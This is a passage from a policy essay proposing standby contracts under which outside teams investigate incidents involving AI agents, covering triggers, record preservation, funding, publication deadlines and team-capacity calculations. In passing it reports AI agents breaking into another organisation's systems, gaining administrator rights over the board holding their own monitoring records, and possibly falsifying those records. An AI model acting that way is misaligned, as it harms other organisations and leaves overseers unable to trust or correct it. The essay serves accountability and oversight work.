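The trigger should be a list of observable events, because the two sides could argue for weeks about whether an incident was "critical". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States has no settled definition of a reportable critical incident four years after passing a law on reporting cyberattacks. The list could include an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems, gaining administrator rights it should not have, or falsifying the records used to monitor it.

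The standby team and a named public official should be able to activate the contract, as well as the developer. Otherwise, auditors could come in only when the developer chose to let them. A victim often won't know whose agents are responsible, so it could have the right to ask every participating developer to check its own logs within two days. This might have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

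The contract should name at least six people for a team of three, so that illness, holidays or a conflict of interest don't delay the start. The developer would vet them once a year and could object only at that point, on grounds of security or a conflict of interest. This annual decision would be harder to abuse than one made after an incident, because the developer wouldn't yet know what the auditors would investigate.

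The standby team would start within three days. Air accident investigators set out sooner because crews have to clear the wreckage, but a developer can copy its records within hours for the team to read later. The wait should count as over only when the team has usable data.

### What the developer must keep and deliver

Preservation of records should begin within six hours, before anyone knows how serious the incident is. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so they could probably have changed or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that they had done so but could not rule it out.

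The developer would also have to preserve the models involved in the incident and let the team run them in isolation. It could cut off its own researchers' access to a model, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, but would still have to give the investigators access.

Some requirements, such as recording the time of each action an agent takes, have to take effect before any incident. The transcripts at OpenAI had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing power available. The investigators had to build their own method for estimating them during the second visit. Recording the times as agents work should be much easier.

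How the developer selects the data matters as much as how quickly it delivers them. OpenAI chose the early transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which favours activity the company already suspects. The contract should require a simpler search rule that the team can inspect, like the one OpenAI used for the later set.

A first package would be due on day 3 and the complete data on day 13. To check completeness, the team would trace 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them. If it could trace fewer than 90, the delivery would count as late. The final data set at OpenAI would have passed this test, but the earlier one would have failed.

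The two sides should also agree on how much computing power and which AI models the team may use for analysis. Approving a second model in advance would give the team an alternative if the first was involved in the incident, as happened at OpenAI.

### Money, publication and refusal

Developers would pay fixed annual shares into a common fund, run by trustees they do not appoint. The fund would pay the team whether or not anything happened and whatever the team found. Brundage and colleagues consider it urgent to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. METR could keep refusing company money and rely on its donors, while the fund paid for teams from other organisations. The fund should also cover computing, so that investigators don't have to rely on free credits from the developer.

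Anthropic's October 2026 terms with METR are a good model for the publication terms of a standby contract. They limit redactions to narrow categories defined beforehand and let METR dispute them in public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The contract should also limit who can propose redactions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a communications department has no obvious role in protecting trade secrets.

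Five working days should be enough for the developer's review. OpenAI commented on four drafts of the Hugging Face report in August, taking about one, five, one and three days. The developer could correct factual errors during those five days, and if it missed the deadline, the team could publish. The developer's board would receive the full report.

An exception would be necessary if a report described a security hole that attackers could still use. The developer could then have up to 30 more days for that passage alone, and the team would check the repair. This check matters because METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published the results of the summer's embedded exercise, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

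The team would also publish a short factual report two weeks after it started. The report would cover which models were involved, what they did and which data were still missing, but leave the causes for later.

If a developer refused access, the team could announce the date of the trigger and list what it had not received. That would help outsiders, who now have to ask the company. For example, in a letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026), a senator asked whether the company had restricted any information for the METR and Redwood investigation.

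Publicity might not be enough, so the developer would also pay the fund for each day of delay and agree not to expand its use of the models involved until it delivered the data. An arbitrator appointed in advance would settle disputes within two days. If the team itself ran late, the restriction on the models would lapse. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the weakness of this kind of rule in its comments on a framework for mandatory government testing. Under that framework, developers may release a model if the government's testers miss their deadline, so the requirement binds developers only to the extent that the testers can keep up.

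A private contract can't give investigators the power to summon witnesses. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues for a regulator that can compel companies to cooperate and hand over evidence. Without creating a new agency, legislators could support a standby arrangement by requiring the largest developers to sign a contract that meets minimum terms.

### Which days disappear

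In this illustrative case, day 0 is the day the developer realises its agents have broken into another organisation. The team, the data and the questions are the same in both columns.

| Step | Without a contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to call outsiders | 3 days (0–3) | 1 day (0–1) |
| Scope and publication terms | 14 days (3–17) | Already settled |
| Staff, security checks and equipment | 10 days (3–13) | 2 days (1–3) |
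| Collection of complete data | 12 days (17–29) | 12 days (1–13) |
| Analysis and writing | 25 days (29–54) | 25 days (13–38) |
| Redaction and publication | 21 days (54–75) | 7 days (38–45) |

The contract brings publication forward by 30 days, from day 75 to day 45. Two of those days come from the faster decision, 14 from the terms and 14 from the redaction deadline. Vetting people in advance saves eight days of work but doesn't bring publication forward, because the team still has to wait for the complete data. The deployment lag falls from 29 days to 13, or from 17 to 3 if partial data counts as usable.

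Almost all the remaining time goes on collecting data, analysing it and reviewing the report. The developer could shorten data collection by preparing more, for instance by storing its transcripts in a form it can search quickly. Analysis is harder to shorten without missing things. The table leaves out the time before the developer notices the incident.

How much time the contract saves depends heavily on how the developer would have behaved without it. If the invented lags are replaced with the Hugging Face investigation's lags of 26 and ten days, the contract saves only 16 days. If the reporting lag is 72 days instead of ten, as it was after the embedded exercise, the contract saves 78 days. A standby contract therefore saves the most time with a slow or reluctant developer, which is also the kind least likely to sign one voluntarily.

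Readers would gain more from the short factual report, which would appear on day 17. Without the contract, they would have no independent account until day 75. The report would rest on incomplete data, so the team would have to avoid explaining motives in it.

### How often the team would be busy

With the contract, the team works for six weeks, from day 3 to day 45. Four incidents a year would therefore occupy one team for 24 weeks out of 52, a load of 0.46. Even at that load, an incident can occur while the team is still working on an earlier one.

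The Erlang loss formula gives the chance that every team is busy when a new incident happens. It assumes that incidents happen at random and independently of one another, and that an incident gets no standby team if none is free at the time. With one team and a load *a* of 0.46, the chance is *a*/(1 + *a*), or about 32 per cent. This can be checked without the formula. With four incidents a year, a free team waits 13 weeks on average for the next one and then works for six, so it is busy for six weeks out of every 19, which is also about 32 per cent.

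With two teams, the formula (*a*²/2)/(1 + *a* + *a*²/2) gives about 7 per cent. Over four years, one team would miss about five incidents and two teams would miss about one.

If the company instead waited for the team to finish, 46 per cent of incidents would be delayed. If every investigation took exactly six weeks, the average delay across all incidents would be about 18 days, cancelling more than half of the 30 days the contract saves.

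| Assumption | Incidents without a free team, one team | Incidents without a free team, two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent incidents a year, six weeks each | 32% | 7% |
| Four independent incidents a year, eight weeks each | 38% | 10% |
| Eight independent incidents a year, six weeks each | 48% | 18% |
| Two pairs of incidents a year, six weeks each | 59% | 19% |

METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents has an initial length of eight weeks. The last row has the same number of incidents as the first, but they arrive two at a time, so a single team always misses at least one of each pair, and misses both if it is still busy with an earlier case.

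Incidents are likely to cluster because they can share a cause, such as Irregular's misconfigured test. Incidents that happen at different times also tend to be discovered together, because one company's disclosure prompts others to search their own records. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all discovered incidents of their own between 20 and 28 July 2026, and two standby teams could not have covered all three.

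The formula also assumes that any free team can work at any developer. If a developer refused people who had recently worked inside a rival, a free team could be unable to help. Two teams from the same evaluator might also both lose access after a security breach, so it would be safer to draw teams from different organisations.

Four incidents a year is an assumption, and the right number depends mostly on what triggers an investigation. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents of AI agents deliberately acting against users' intentions. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents at that company alone that he says showed a loss of control. If 80 incidents in one year each needed a six-week investigation, they would keep more than nine teams busy all year. The contract should therefore reserve the full team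 for the most serious cases and require only preserved records and a short outside check for the rest.

### Objections

Standby specialists cost money even when they are idle. With two teams and four independent incidents a year, each team would spend only about a fifth of its time on incidents. At METR's highest advertised salary, six people would cost about $3 million a year before other expenses. If five large developers shared this equally, each would pay about $600,000, which they could easily afford.

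The scarcity of these people is a bigger problem than their pay. They could do other work between incidents, as air accident investigators do, if they could drop it within three days. Document reviews and research are easier to interrupt than a pre-release test with a fixed date. The older cases only partly support the objection about cost. Cost was one of the doubts about a standing UN brigade, which governments never created, but the UN paid to keep weapons inspectors ready for Iraq.

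Retained auditors may also grow dependent on the companies they investigate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI could have limited the investigators' future access, stopped giving them free computing or declined to invite them again. A five-year contract with an outside fund would remove most of these threats while it lasted, but they would return as renewal approached. The trustees, not the developer, should therefore choose the team at renewal.

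Even with independent funding, auditors could lose objectivity as they get to know a developer's staff. The nuclear inspectorate's early experience neither confirmed nor ruled out such a loss. The risk should be smaller for a standby team, which would spend less time with the staff it oversees than resident inspectors or embedded evaluators do.

The British studies kept on standby for a pandemic strongly support the objection that terms go out of date. The clauses on money and publication should last for years, but the two sides would need to update the list of data and systems at least every quarter. They should also hold unannounced rehearsals twice a year in which the developer has to deliver real transcripts.

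Several companies may need the same auditors at once, and older cases show a similar problem. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear inspectorate diverted staff from the programme it was trying to expand. A standby contract that promised one team to five developers would have the same weakness unless it included a rule for deciding who gets the team first. The trustees could send the team to the incident with the greatest continuing danger, while the other developers would have their evidence preserved and wait in a queue. The trustees should also publish how many teams exist and how many developers rely on them, so that nobody mistakes a shared team for a reserved one.

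Finally, a company could still delay after signing. It could dispute the trigger, deliver incomplete data or claim that every important finding is a trade secret. The peacekeeping list shows that a promise is unreliable when the party that made it can refuse without penalty. The contract can't prevent delay, but it would establish when each delay began, penalize it and give someone outside the company the right to report it. If the company preferred the penalty to opening its records, only a law could force it to let the team in.
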